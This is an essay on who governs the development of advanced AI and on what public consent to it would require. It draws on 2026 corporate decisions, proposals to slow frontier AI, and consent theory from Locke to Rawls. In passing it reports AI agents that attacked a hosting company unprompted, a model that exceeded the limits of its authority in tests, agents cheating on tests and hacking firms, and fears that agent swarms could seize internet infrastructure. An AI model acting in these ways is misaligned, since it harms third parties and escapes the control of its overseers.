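# Who decides the direction of AI, and whether the public will help shape the social contract that follows

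## The question and the terms it needs

The main political questions about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are who decides how it develops and on what terms people will live with the results. A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, train the most capable systems, and a few governments decide how far to restrain or support them. If the technology develops as its makers expect, it will take over much of the work most people do for a living. That would unsettle the social contract, meaning the written and unwritten terms on which people accept a political and economic order and share its burdens and gains.

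On the CBS programme *60 Minutes*, the journalist Anderson Cooper remarked to Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, that nobody had voted for a change of this size. Amodei agreed, and said it made him "deeply uncomfortable" that a few companies and a few people were making the decisions. When Cooper asked, "Who elected you and Sam Altman?", referring to the head of the rival company OpenAI, Amodei answered, "No one. Honestly, no one" (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*).

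The interview appears to have aired on Sunday 16 November 2025, because Reason's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI Needs More Regulation* (2025), published three days later, places it "on Sunday". A clip circulated again a year later, and Townhall's *Should Voters Get a Say on AI?* (2026) wrongly dates the conversation to November 2026. Cooper had left the programme by then, as CBS News' *Anderson Cooper to depart "60 Minutes" at end of season* had put his exit in May.

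Amodei conceded less than the clip suggests. He gave his discomfort as a reason for "responsible and thoughtful regulation" but did not propose a vote. Ten months later, in a second interview with Cooper, this time on CNN, he said the technology "belongs to all of us". International Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI* reports that he asked for a better balance between government oversight and private control.

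Some critics doubt Amodei's motives. The magazine Reason argues that regulation would protect Anthropic, which can afford to comply, from newcomers that cannot. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, made a similar charge that month. He saw Anthropic's warning of an AI-run cyberattack as a way to frighten legislators into restricting freely available models. Both may be right about the incentives, but voters still did not choose Amodei or Meta to decide the direction of AI.

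Townhall argues that AI leaders such as Amodei and Altman should not be elected. It says fear outweighs other motives, so a society that voted on every advance would stop advancing, and that ordinary voters are poor at imagining what does not yet exist. It adds that companies already answer to customers, who reward useful products, and to a government that regulates the effects. The Fulcrum disagrees, arguing that a democracy should not let "a room of computer scientists" make choices that may do irreversible harm for generations.

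Townhall's point about foresight is fair, and it also applies to chief executives. The appeal to the market is weaker. Customers can discipline a company by refusing to buy, but a clerk who loses her job to a system her employer bought isn't the customer. She depends on the other check, government. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* reported that, at the time of the interview, Congress had passed no law requiring commercial developers to test their systems for safety.

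### Direction now, settlement later

According to the same column, democracy belongs "in deciding who holds power and how far that power reaches", which leaves the public a larger role than the column's conclusion suggests. If AI changes who holds power, it raises a democratic question even for readers who would never put a technology to the vote.

Cooper was asking who decides the direction of AI. Direction here covers how fast developers improve their systems, which safeguards they adopt and who gets access, in the period before transformative AI arrives. Transformative AI means AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did, chiefly by doing most of the work that people are now paid to do. Settlement is what someone will have to decide afterwards, including who owns the systems, who or what is taxed, what income people without jobs receive, and whether rulers still have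 to listen to those people.

Answering one question does not answer the other. A referendum could approve the building of transformative AI but set no terms for sharing the proceeds. A company that consulted nobody could still give most of its profits to the public, and people would then have a good settlement that they had no part in making.

The order matters because of bargaining power: what a group can withhold or do that makes others give it a share. Workers can strike. Soldiers and police can refuse orders, and taxpayers can resist a state that depends on their money. Now suppose that AI does most of the work. A strike costs an employer little if machines keep the business running. The treasury collects its revenue from the owners of those machines. Automated surveillance and weapons reduce the number of people whose obedience a ruler needs. The law may not have changed at all, and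 everyone may still have a vote, but the threats that stood behind the law have weakened one after another. People who then sit down to negotiate the settlement may find that they have nothing to withhold. (Economists and political theorists have built models of this loss.)

So anyone who wants a share later has a reason to secure it early, while others still need their cooperation. But an early promise is hard to make believable when the promiser will later have both the power and the motive to break it. This is known as the commitment problem. A company may sincerely promise today to share its future profits, but that promise would matter most to the public when the company could most easily ignore it.

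There are decent reasons to think this is too gloomy. Pensioners do little paid work, yet few governments risk angering them, which suggests that people can have political influence through their votes even if they do little work. But pensioners vote in states that still run on workers' taxes, so their influence is weak evidence about a state that needs hardly any workers. An economy run by AI might also be so rich that a tiny fraction of its output would keep everyone in comfort, and nobody would need to force the owners to share. But nothing would oblige them to, and people could live comfortably without having a say in government. If the public loses power while others set the direction of AI, it may therefore lack that power when the new social contract is settled, though how likely this is remains in dispute.

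### Developers, superintelligence and legitimacy

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are frontier developers now, but a company that falls behind stops being one. The thousands of firms that build products on other companies' models are not frontier developers.

Superintelligence means AI that far outperforms the best humans in nearly every field. In CBS News' *Why Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei spends so much time warning*, Amodei predicts something close to this, AI that is "smarter than most or all humans in most or all ways". The term describes ability, whereas "transformative" describes effect, and AI can be one without being the other. Cheap systems that were competent at ordinary office and factory work could transform an economy without outdoing the best human at anything. A superintelligent system that its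 owner reserved for weapons research might not affect most jobs for some years. Forecasters often prefer the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), for AI that roughly matches or exceeds people across most mental work, but their definitions differ enough to shift their predicted arrival dates by years.

A decision is legitimate if it gives the people it binds reason to accept it even when they disagree with it. People whose candidate loses a fair election have such a reason, but people living under a government installed by a coup do not, even if it rules well. Townhall observes that a vote can provide legitimacy without competence. Competence is also possible without legitimacy, since Amodei might make excellent decisions and still have no answer to Cooper. Theories of consent differ on which procedures would make the building of advanced AI legitimate.

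Legitimacy and bargaining power are different, but they are easy to confuse because groups with one often have the other. A dock union that can close a port has bargaining power whether or not its demands are fair. Future generations have a strong claim to a voice in irreversible decisions but no way to press it. Much of the worry about AI is that most living people could also end up with a strong claim to a voice and no bargaining power.

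### The present bargain

Under the social contract in rich democracies, people work, pay tax, vote, and serve when the state calls on them, on a jury or, in some countries, in the army. In return they receive an income, protection from violence and destitution, and a say in government. Nobody signed this contract, and its terms developed over time. For Thomas Hobbes, writing in the seventeenth century, it meant little more than obedience in exchange for safety. Industrial societies added schooling, pensions, health care and unemployment insurance.

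The parts of the social contract depend on one another. Wages support households and also fund the state. In the United States, taxes on personal income and payrolls bring in more than four-fifths of federal revenue, and the tax on corporate profits brings in about a tenth. A government that relies on taxing wages has a practical interest in keeping people healthy, educated and employed, whatever it thinks of their rights. If income moved from wages to the profits of AI companies, the government would have to raise its money elsewhere, and that interest would weaken.

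The exchange holds only loosely for individuals. Children and many disabled people receive support without earning wages, and parents and other carers do essential work that no employer pays for. Many migrants work and pay tax for years without a vote. Contribution is tied to reward because society as a whole depends on the work of most of its members, and transformative AI threatens that dependence. Societies have always renegotiated their social contracts as technology changed, but they did so while employers and states still needed large numbers of people.

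By late 2025, the bargain had begun to strain for people entering some occupations, though most workers' bargaining power was intact. Amodei told CBS News that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within one to five years. Reason replied that such a loss, spread over five years, would equal about six weeks of normal turnover in the labour market, citing a calculation by Robert Atkinson, head of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation. It also cited a Stanford study that found a 6 per cent fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI.

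### How long there is to negotiate

In November 2026 the best outside evidence on the speed of AI development was a study of Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that measures what AI systems can do. METR examined the company's internal data and interviewed its staff from 12 August to 29 October. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the range of uncertainty as 1.3 to 3 times the old rate, and reports METR's rough estimate that the use of AI in Anthropic's own research accounts for 80 per cent of the acceleration. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that people still direct that research and use the models mainly as assistants.

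Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them would give other developers a roadmap for going faster. He may well be right, but the public then has to rely on the word of METR and of a company with a stake in the answer to judge how much time it has.

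The writer Ramez Naam thinks, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that the popular charts of AI progress mislead. He uses figures that OpenAI and Google have published on real work inside their own companies. At a success rate of 80 per cent, models could handle tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he adjusted for faulty instructions and tools, and about nine minutes at Google. Extrapolating from benchmark tests gives tasks 33 times longer for OpenAI and 41 times longer for Google. His figures and METR's can both be correct, since progress may have doubled on tidy tasks with checkable answers while untidy work lags behind. METR warns that its index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate the real improvement.

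Forecasts of where this leads differ by years. The AI Futures Project, a small research group, published a scenario in April 2025 in which AI takes over its own development in 2027. At the end of 2025 the group moved its dates back. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* gives the new dates as "around 2030" for the project leader Daniel Kokotajlo's own forecast and 2034 for superintelligence. By February 2026 the group judged that progress was about two-thirds as fast as in its scenario, and Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports a range of 2029 to 2032 for AGI. The group has updated its forecasts since. METR's findings led some observers to expect faster progress. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz says that a naive extrapolation puts fully self-improving AI less than a year off, but he allows that the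 estimates could be wrong or that progress could hit a bottleneck.

The evidence Naam collects points to later dates. He estimates that the original scenario overstates the length of tasks AI can handle in real work by a factor of more than 100, and that between June and October 2026 this length grew far more slowly at OpenAI than the scenario predicted.

A few years make a large difference to the social contract. If the naive extrapolation is right, fully self-improving AI will arrive before the 2028 US presidential election; by 2034, the country will have held both that election and the next. A public wealth fund, which holds shares or other assets on behalf of all citizens, could grow large through modest contributions over two decades, but to do so in four years it would need a huge initial endowment. Institutions also absorb technology slowly. Observer suggests that the AI already in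 use would take more than a decade to work through labour markets and organisations even if progress stopped today. That would give people longer to negotiate than the earliest dates imply, unless the owners of the most advanced systems gain decisive power first.

### What each kind of evidence can answer

Laws, contracts, company charters and release decisions largely show who now decides the direction of AI, and sometimes who tried to stop a decision. Whether those who decide have the right to do so is a question for political theory, which documents and opinion polls cannot settle.

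The loss of bargaining power is a prediction about an economy that does not exist yet. Economists study it with models, which show what would follow if, say, machines could replace labour in every task, but not whether machines will do so. History offers examples of real bargains between the powerful and everyone else, including the accidents that shaped them. But it is a limited guide, because in nearly every case the powerful still needed people to work and fight.

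Evidence about what the public wants also comes in several forms. Surveys record the answers of people who may have thought little about AI, and they often miss salience, the weight voters give an issue relative to others. A citizens' panel is a group chosen by lot to mirror the population. It shows what people recommend after they have heard the evidence and debated it, but by then the members know more than the public they represent. Elections, referendums and union ballots show what people choose when the result binds them. These votes cover only the question on the ballot, and a vote for a candidate also reflects the voter's views on other issues besides AI.

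Costed proposals for the settlement itself estimate how much a given tax or fund would pay each person if profits reached a stated level. Field trials of cash payments and the few existing public dividends show how people behave once they receive the money. But nearly all the recipients so far have lived in economies where most adults could still find work.

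## Who decides the direction of AI development now

A few dozen founders, directors and trustees formally control the leading American AI developers, but governments have some power over them. Two state attorneys general set conditions on OpenAI in 2025, and in 2026 federal officials, the European Commission and the Illinois legislature each gained or used authority over what developers do.

### Who controls the companies

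The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, controls OpenAI's business, which became a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The directors of such a company must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in their states, could have challenged the change but allowed it after OpenAI made 20 concessions. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, signed his office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) "on behalf of the People of the State of California". Voters elect both attorneys general, so this is probably the closest any public has come to having a say in how OpenAI governs itself.

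When OpenAI's corporate directors decide on safety and security, they may consider only OpenAI's mission to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. The watchdog group Not For Private Gain (2026) considers this the most important concession. The Foundation appoints the corporation's directors and can remove them. Its Safety and Security Committee can also stop a release, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. Delaware's attorney general gets advance notice of significant changes in governance.

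The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The boards' membership supports his view. Transformer found that the two boards were virtually identical at the time of the restructuring, and that only Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who heads the safety committee, sat only on the Foundation's board. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes a partial remedy that gave OpenAI a year to have at least two Foundation directors who do not also serve the corporation. Even then, most of the Foundation directors, who have the power to overrule the company, could also sit on its board. Weissman was judging the years before the concessions, though, and a single case in which the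 Foundation blocked something the company wanted would be strong evidence against his view.

Anthropic's main safeguard is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial interest in the company. Anthropic says their expertise covers AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes the original design, in which the trustees first elected one of five directors and would later elect three. They now elect four of seven. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trustees can replace directors but cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves, so their power over Amodei is indirect.

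Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026, and the listing gave the founders a second means of control. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Founder LLC, a company owned by the seven co-founders, holds a single share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters. A majority of the seven directs that share, so four people can decide any such vote, including the election of the directors whom the Trust does not choose. Someone who bought every share on public sale would still be outvoted. The founders would also keep their majority if they sold their own shares, since UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC* reports that their voting power does not depend on their economic stake.

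There is a reasonable case for this arrangement, because Anthropic warned investors that it might delay or abandon profitable opportunities for the sake of its public purpose, and ordinary shareholders might punish managers who did that. But founders whom investors cannot remove can also ignore investors who want more caution. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta through shares that carry ten votes each. For years Meta resisted shareholders who raised children's safety at its annual meetings, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve such concerns, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. Elon Musk's xAI is now part of his rocket company SpaceX, whose listing in June concentrated power in him. Control at Anthropic is more widely shared, since Amodei has one of seven votes.

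Financial commitments, as well as votes, constrain a company that wants to slow down. The Tech Portal puts Anthropic's commitments to buy and lease computing power and other infrastructure at about $895 billion, which is 13 years of revenue at the rate of its latest quarter. Only about $70 billion of this falls due within 12 months, and Anthropic had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments before the listing brought in more. It could therefore afford a delay of weeks or months, but a slowdown that held back its growth for years would be much harder to pay for, even if its trustees wanted one.

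### Six decisions of 2026

In February, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets safety conditions for its own work. Version 3.0 removed a pledge to pause development if the company's safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change was a small instance of the commitment problem, because nobody outside Anthropic could enforce the original pledge.

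By contrast, OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused for two weeks the training that prepares its latest models for release. In July, a swarm of its AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within the limits of its authority in internal tests.

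The next day President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* names the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Musk, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that they promised internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it appears to have no legal force.

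The other two decisions are laws. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the parts that cover general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The Commission can demand information from developers, order them to withdraw a model, and fine them up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover. Illinois followed California and New York in July with SB 315, which The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* groups with their transparency laws.

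| Decision | Who decided | Outside input | Who could overrule it | Could the public see the reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its pause pledge (February) | Anthropic's leaders and board | No public consultation; company rules provide for advice from the Trust | The Trust, by replacing directors | Yes, in the published policy |
| Illinois SB 315 (July) | State legislature and governor | Companies, including Anthropic, which backed the bill | Later legislatures, the courts, Congress | Yes, in the bill and the recorded votes |
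| EU powers over general-purpose models (2 August) | European Parliament and member states, in 2024 | Companies, researchers and campaign groups | EU lawmakers and courts | Yes, in the law and the debates on it |
| OpenAI pauses some training (August) | OpenAI | No public consultation | The Foundation, through the board it appoints | Partly, in a company statement |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | OpenAI | No public consultation | The Foundation, through the board it appoints | Partly, through a newspaper report |
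| White House Accord (29 September) | Trump and six executives | The companies that signed | Any signer, by ignoring it; Congress, by legislating | The text, but not the bargaining behind it |

The two laws do best on every question about the public's role, but they were slow. The Commission's powers over these models began two years after the AI Act was adopted, while OpenAI reacted to the July attack within weeks. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

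Governments can act faster than that when they already have the powers. Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls, Fortune (2026) reports. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers, because officials judged its capabilities similar to those that had led to the restrictions on Anthropic. These interventions probably overrode developers' own plans more than any others that year. They needed no new vote in Congress and no public hearing, so they were fast but lacked the openness that makes the two laws compare well in the table.

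State legislators want to go further. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the lead sponsors of what they call the three strongest state laws described recent reports of AI agents cheating on tests and hacking companies as a "warning shot". However, Congress could override all of their laws with a weaker national rule.

### Calls from inside the industry

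On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of frontier AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Amodei, two of his co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI development. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, describes this as a request to prepare the means of coordinating later. The letter does not ask anyone to slow down. By the time Mowshowitz wrote, 1,224 people had signed it.

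The employees turned to Washington because of a problem that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes. Each company might prefer that all of them slow down, but one that slows alone loses ground to the rest, and the technology arrives at much the same time anyway. So even companies that would rather slow down keep going. They may also break competition law if they agree among themselves to limit what they produce. An outside authority could change the situation by binding them all at once.

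In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a three-step plan. Amodei argued for it because AI was speeding up its own development and because the attack on Hugging Face showed what a misaligned swarm of agents might do if it were more capable. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over much of the internet's infrastructure. First, every frontier developer would give outside evaluators the same access as employees to check whether the company kept its safety promises, much as government supervisors already work inside banks. Companies in democracies would then agree on common standards and limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and Sam Altman said OpenAI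 would do the same.

Amodei also wrote that "society must have a say in how this technology is used" and that a slower pace would leave time for public deliberation. But his three steps give the work to companies, evaluators and governments, and the public would take part only through the governments it elects. He wanted companies to begin without waiting for governments. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his argument that laws take time, so companies "can and should voluntarily work together to set standards".

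In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that the AI industry should not police itself. He agrees with Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that a commercial race makes harm more likely, and his argument does not depend on doubting Amodei's sincerity. Anthropic was leading the race when Amodei proposed slowing it, and a limit on everyone's progress could keep the companies in the same order, even if nobody designed it to. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political theorist Landemore (2026) would give the decision about pace to a citizens' assembly independent of both companies and governments.

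Karpf's objection is stronger against the second step than the first. Embedded evaluators take some power from a company, since they can report what its managers would prefer to hide. But if companies agreed on how fast to develop AI, the same few people who make decisions about everyone's future now would still be making them.

### Washington and Beijing

Trump refused, saying "Whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that he repeatedly called the warnings about AI a "hoax" and blamed "negative forces" for them. He also ruled out federal regulation, although some of the companies had just asked for it.

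Trump's position is stronger than his language suggests. If the United States slowed down and China did not, American voters might have to live with AI on Beijing's terms, and no American institution could then repair the mistake. Trump also has a claim to decide that none of the executives has, because he won a national election, though few people based their vote on AI in 2024. The argument about China also depends on the size of the American lead. Romero thinks China is too far behind for a modest slowdown to erase that lead.

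The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and keep China out of the global governance of the technology. That reaction had some basis, since Amodei had also backed tighter limits on the sale of advanced chips to China. Even so, on 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the technology. Reuters reported that the two governments described the talks differently. The channel could help build the trust that a later agreement would need, but it does not limit how fast either country develops AI.

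On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, a senior defence official and the head of the federal personnel office. The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, and is to coordinate the government's dealings with consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. El Cronista found no timetable in the announcement, no statement of the Force's authority and no role for it in enforcing the accord. Clayton has said it will examine existing law and consider what Congress could do. He cited the model of finance, where regulators worked with the industry to develop ways of measuring risk.

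### After the listing

*Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* (Hindustan Times) reports that, on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary over safety and said the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure". That promise is attractive if a president is demanding the early release of a dangerous model, but less so if an elected legislature wants something Amodei thinks unwise. Protesters outside the company's San Francisco headquarters that day wanted more political pressure. *Critics are worried about Anthropic's influence after first day of public trading* (Bond, 2026) quotes one of their chants: "Just ask the state to regulate." Police arrested a handful of protesters there and in New York.

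Amodei asked the state to regulate AI in a second essay, published on 30 November, which outlined legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* summarises the outline. Companies would have to assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally. Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block those it judged unsafe. A developer might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor. Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

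This goes well beyond the accord, because a government that can block a model can overrule the company that made it. But Amodei left the decision about whether to halt AI development to the developers. He called a halt "infeasible and undesirable" and added that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop", where "we" means Anthropic. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want Congress to decide instead, with a bill that would permanently ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

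Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, attacks the strategy behind both essays. Amodei hopes to start a "race to the top", in which a safe and successful company shames or tempts its rivals into copying its precautions. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic must also race towards superintelligence to stay successful, which pushes its rivals to go faster too. Amodei's evidence is that competitors copy Anthropic's practices once job candidates start citing them. Altman's quick promise on evaluators fits that account, but it does not answer Mowshowitz's objection, because a company can let evaluators in and still speed up.

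### Motives

None of these documents shows why anyone agreed to them. The executives who signed the accord may have feared the public, since many communities were fighting new data centres and the midterm elections were five weeks away. They may equally have wanted to prevent a binding law, to please a president whose officials could delay their products, or to stop their own agents from breaking into other companies' systems.

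Critics read Amodei's September essay as marketing for the share sale, and a company about to list does have reason to look responsible. But he published the stricter proposals, and disclosed the delay in training, 11 days after trading began, which is some evidence against that reading, though weak. If he had only wanted to sell shares, he would have had less reason to continue after the listing. He would still have had some, because each co-founder holds shares worth about $23 billion, and most of these are locked up for as long as a year. The founders have also pledged 80 per cent of their equity to charity, which makes simple greed a less likely motive but isn't evidence about whether they want to keep control.

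Of the 1,134 signatories to the employees' letter, 267 had withheld their names when the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list in *Pacing the Frontier* on the day it appeared. Perhaps they feared their employers, though that seems less likely at Anthropic, where Amodei himself had signed. Seventy signatories, about 6 per cent, gave reasons in public comments, and they were free to leave out any that embarrassed them.

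Better evidence would come from drafts, internal messages and testimony under oath, which usually become public only when a court or legislature demands them. The listing also requires Anthropic to publish quarterly accounts and describe the main risks to its business, and it can be sued if it misleads investors. If its managers come to see public opposition as a serious threat to profits, they will have to say so in public filings.

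## What would count as public consent to advanced AI

In November 2026 Amodei wrote that his essays constantly call for AI "to be governed by legitimate democratic processes". The journalist Garrison Lovely, who quotes him in Obsolete, replied that such a process would have to start with whether to build the technology at all. They disagree about what the public must do before a decision counts as its own. Philosophers have argued about that for more than three centuries, mostly about governments.

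Their answers are easiest to compare on a single case. Suppose a well-funded company in San Francisco, acting within the law, decides to train a system it expects to be superintelligent. Nobody has voted on it, as Anderson Cooper pointed out to Amodei, but the public might have consented in some other way.

### Express and tacit consent

In *The Second Treatise of Civil Government* (1690), John Locke holds that people are naturally free and equal, so nobody can subject them to political power without their consent. Every member of a community must agree to join it. After that, the majority decides for everyone, because a community that needed unanimity for each act would not last long. Express consent to the training run would therefore require approval from a majority, or from a legislature that acts for one, and the company has neither.

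The company's lawyers could find a defence in the same book that works for most software, but a system that might kill people, or let its owner rule them, is not the company's private business. Locke lets people use their possessions as they see fit, and a man who gathers acorns in the woods does not need the consent of all mankind to eat them. The company might say that it, too, is only using what it owns, its chips and electricity. But Locke also forbids people to harm one another's lives, health or liberty, and says that anyone who tries to get another person into his absolute power puts himself into a state of war with that person.

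Locke also recognises tacit consent. Anyone who owns land in a country, lodges there for a week or travels on its highways agrees to obey its laws while they do so. The traveller agrees only to obey the law while he is on the road, and many people's use of AI products looks like a similarly limited agreement. Someone who asks Claude to correct a letter accepts, at most, the terms of that service. She does not authorise Anthropic to build a successor that could take her job, and closing the app would not protect her from it.

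David Hume raised the classic objection to tacit consent in *Of the Original Contract*. Staying in a country shows consent only if a person believes he has a choice, and a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives on his daily wages has none. Hume compares him to a man who was carried aboard a ship while asleep, and who does not accept the captain's authority just by not jumping into the sea. People who object to superintelligence have even less choice, since the peasant could at least in principle have reached another country. An AI company's engineers and shareholders come closest to tacit consent, because they resemble Hume's best example of it, a foreigner who settles in a country after learning about its ruler and laws.

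Hume thought consent was the best foundation a government could have, but so rare that governments must also rest on something else. He did not conclude that governments without consent are illegitimate. Most rulers took power by force, and in time their subjects got used to them. The company could argue that it should not have to pass a test that almost every government has failed, and that people will get used to superintelligence as they did to electricity. But Hume's reasoning protects existing arrangements, because overturning them causes disorder. He wrote of drastic change that "violent innovations no individual is entitled to make". He meant changes to constitutions, but his warning seems to apply also to building a machine that could overturn one.

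### The general will

Jean-Jacques Rousseau, in *The Social Contract* (1762), asks for more than acquiescence. He argues that laws leave people free only if they express the general will, which aims at the common interest. In the chapter SparkNotes reproduces as *Whether the general will is fallible*, he contrasts this with the will of all, which is only the sum of private interests. Rousseau would have Americans vote on the training run by asking whether it was good for the community. If they asked what it would do to their own jobs and savings, the result would be the will of all.

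The company fails this test because it asks nobody. A referendum could fail it too, because Rousseau requires citizens to have adequate information, and the company holds most of the information about its own system. Rousseau also warns that when one association outweighs all the others, its private opinion replaces the general will. An expensive campaign by AI companies might have that effect.

Rousseau also says that the graver the question, the closer the vote should be to unanimous, but that a smaller majority, even of one vote, may be enough when a decision is urgent. Superintelligence is about as grave as a question can be, and those who fear losing a race with China also consider it urgent. The two rules therefore conflict here, but neither allows a company to skip the vote.

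Even a unanimous vote might not be enough to authorize an AI system that nobody could later switch off, because today's voters would be deciding for people who could never reverse the choice. Rousseau denies that parents can give away their children's liberty "irrevocably and without conditions", and Locke denies that people can consent to their own enslavement. By this reasoning, a public could legitimately approve a system that its descendants could shut down, but perhaps no majority could approve a permanent one.

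Rousseau's general will is dangerous because he would force dissenters to obey it and call this forcing them to be free. In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, Masley criticizes a similar idea, that democracy means finding the majority's true values and pushing minorities to go along with them. Masley's objection is strong against letting a majority write the values of a superintelligent system, but weaker against letting a majority forbid training such a system, since people could still live by whatever values they liked.

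### Choosing without knowing your place

The American philosopher John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), considered hypothetical consent, which is what people would agree to under fair conditions. He imagined them choosing the principles of their society from behind a veil of ignorance. *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* explains that people behind the veil do not know their social status, race, gender, wealth, abilities or education, so they cannot favour themselves. Rawls thought they would choose equal basic liberties for everyone, and accept inequalities only if positions were open to all under fair conditions and the inequalities brought the greatest benefit to the least advantaged.

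Someone behind the veil of ignorance doesn't know whether she will be a founder of the company or a clerk its system replaces, so she would want to know how the clerk fares. The training run could pass this test if binding terms gave people like the clerk a secure income and protected their liberties, but it fails because the company has offered no terms.

Scholars disagree about whether Rawls's principles apply to companies. Some scholars discussed in *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* would apply them only to institutions with the legal power to coerce. On that reading, the veil of ignorance would test the laws that allow the training run, not the company's decision.

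Rawls thought people behind the veil would make the worst position as good as possible, a rule known as maximin. The economist John Harsanyi used the same kind of thought experiment but thought they would maximise the overall return. A column in Daily Maverick quotes the campaigner Tristan Harris, who says that leading AI executives privately put the chance of utopia at 80 per cent and of human extinction at 20 per cent. He doesn't name the executives, so the figures are useful only as an illustration.

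If life as it is now is worth 1, extinction 0 and utopia U, building the system is worth 0.8 × U on average. This is more than 1 when U is above 1.25, so Harsanyi's chooser would take the gamble if utopia were more than 25 per cent better than the present. A maximin chooser would compare only the worst outcomes, 0 with the system and 1 without it, and refuse however good utopia might be. Her refusal would weaken if she considered someone dying of a disease the system could cure, because that person's present is worth little more than 0. People behind the veil are impartial, but they can still disagree about how much risk to take.

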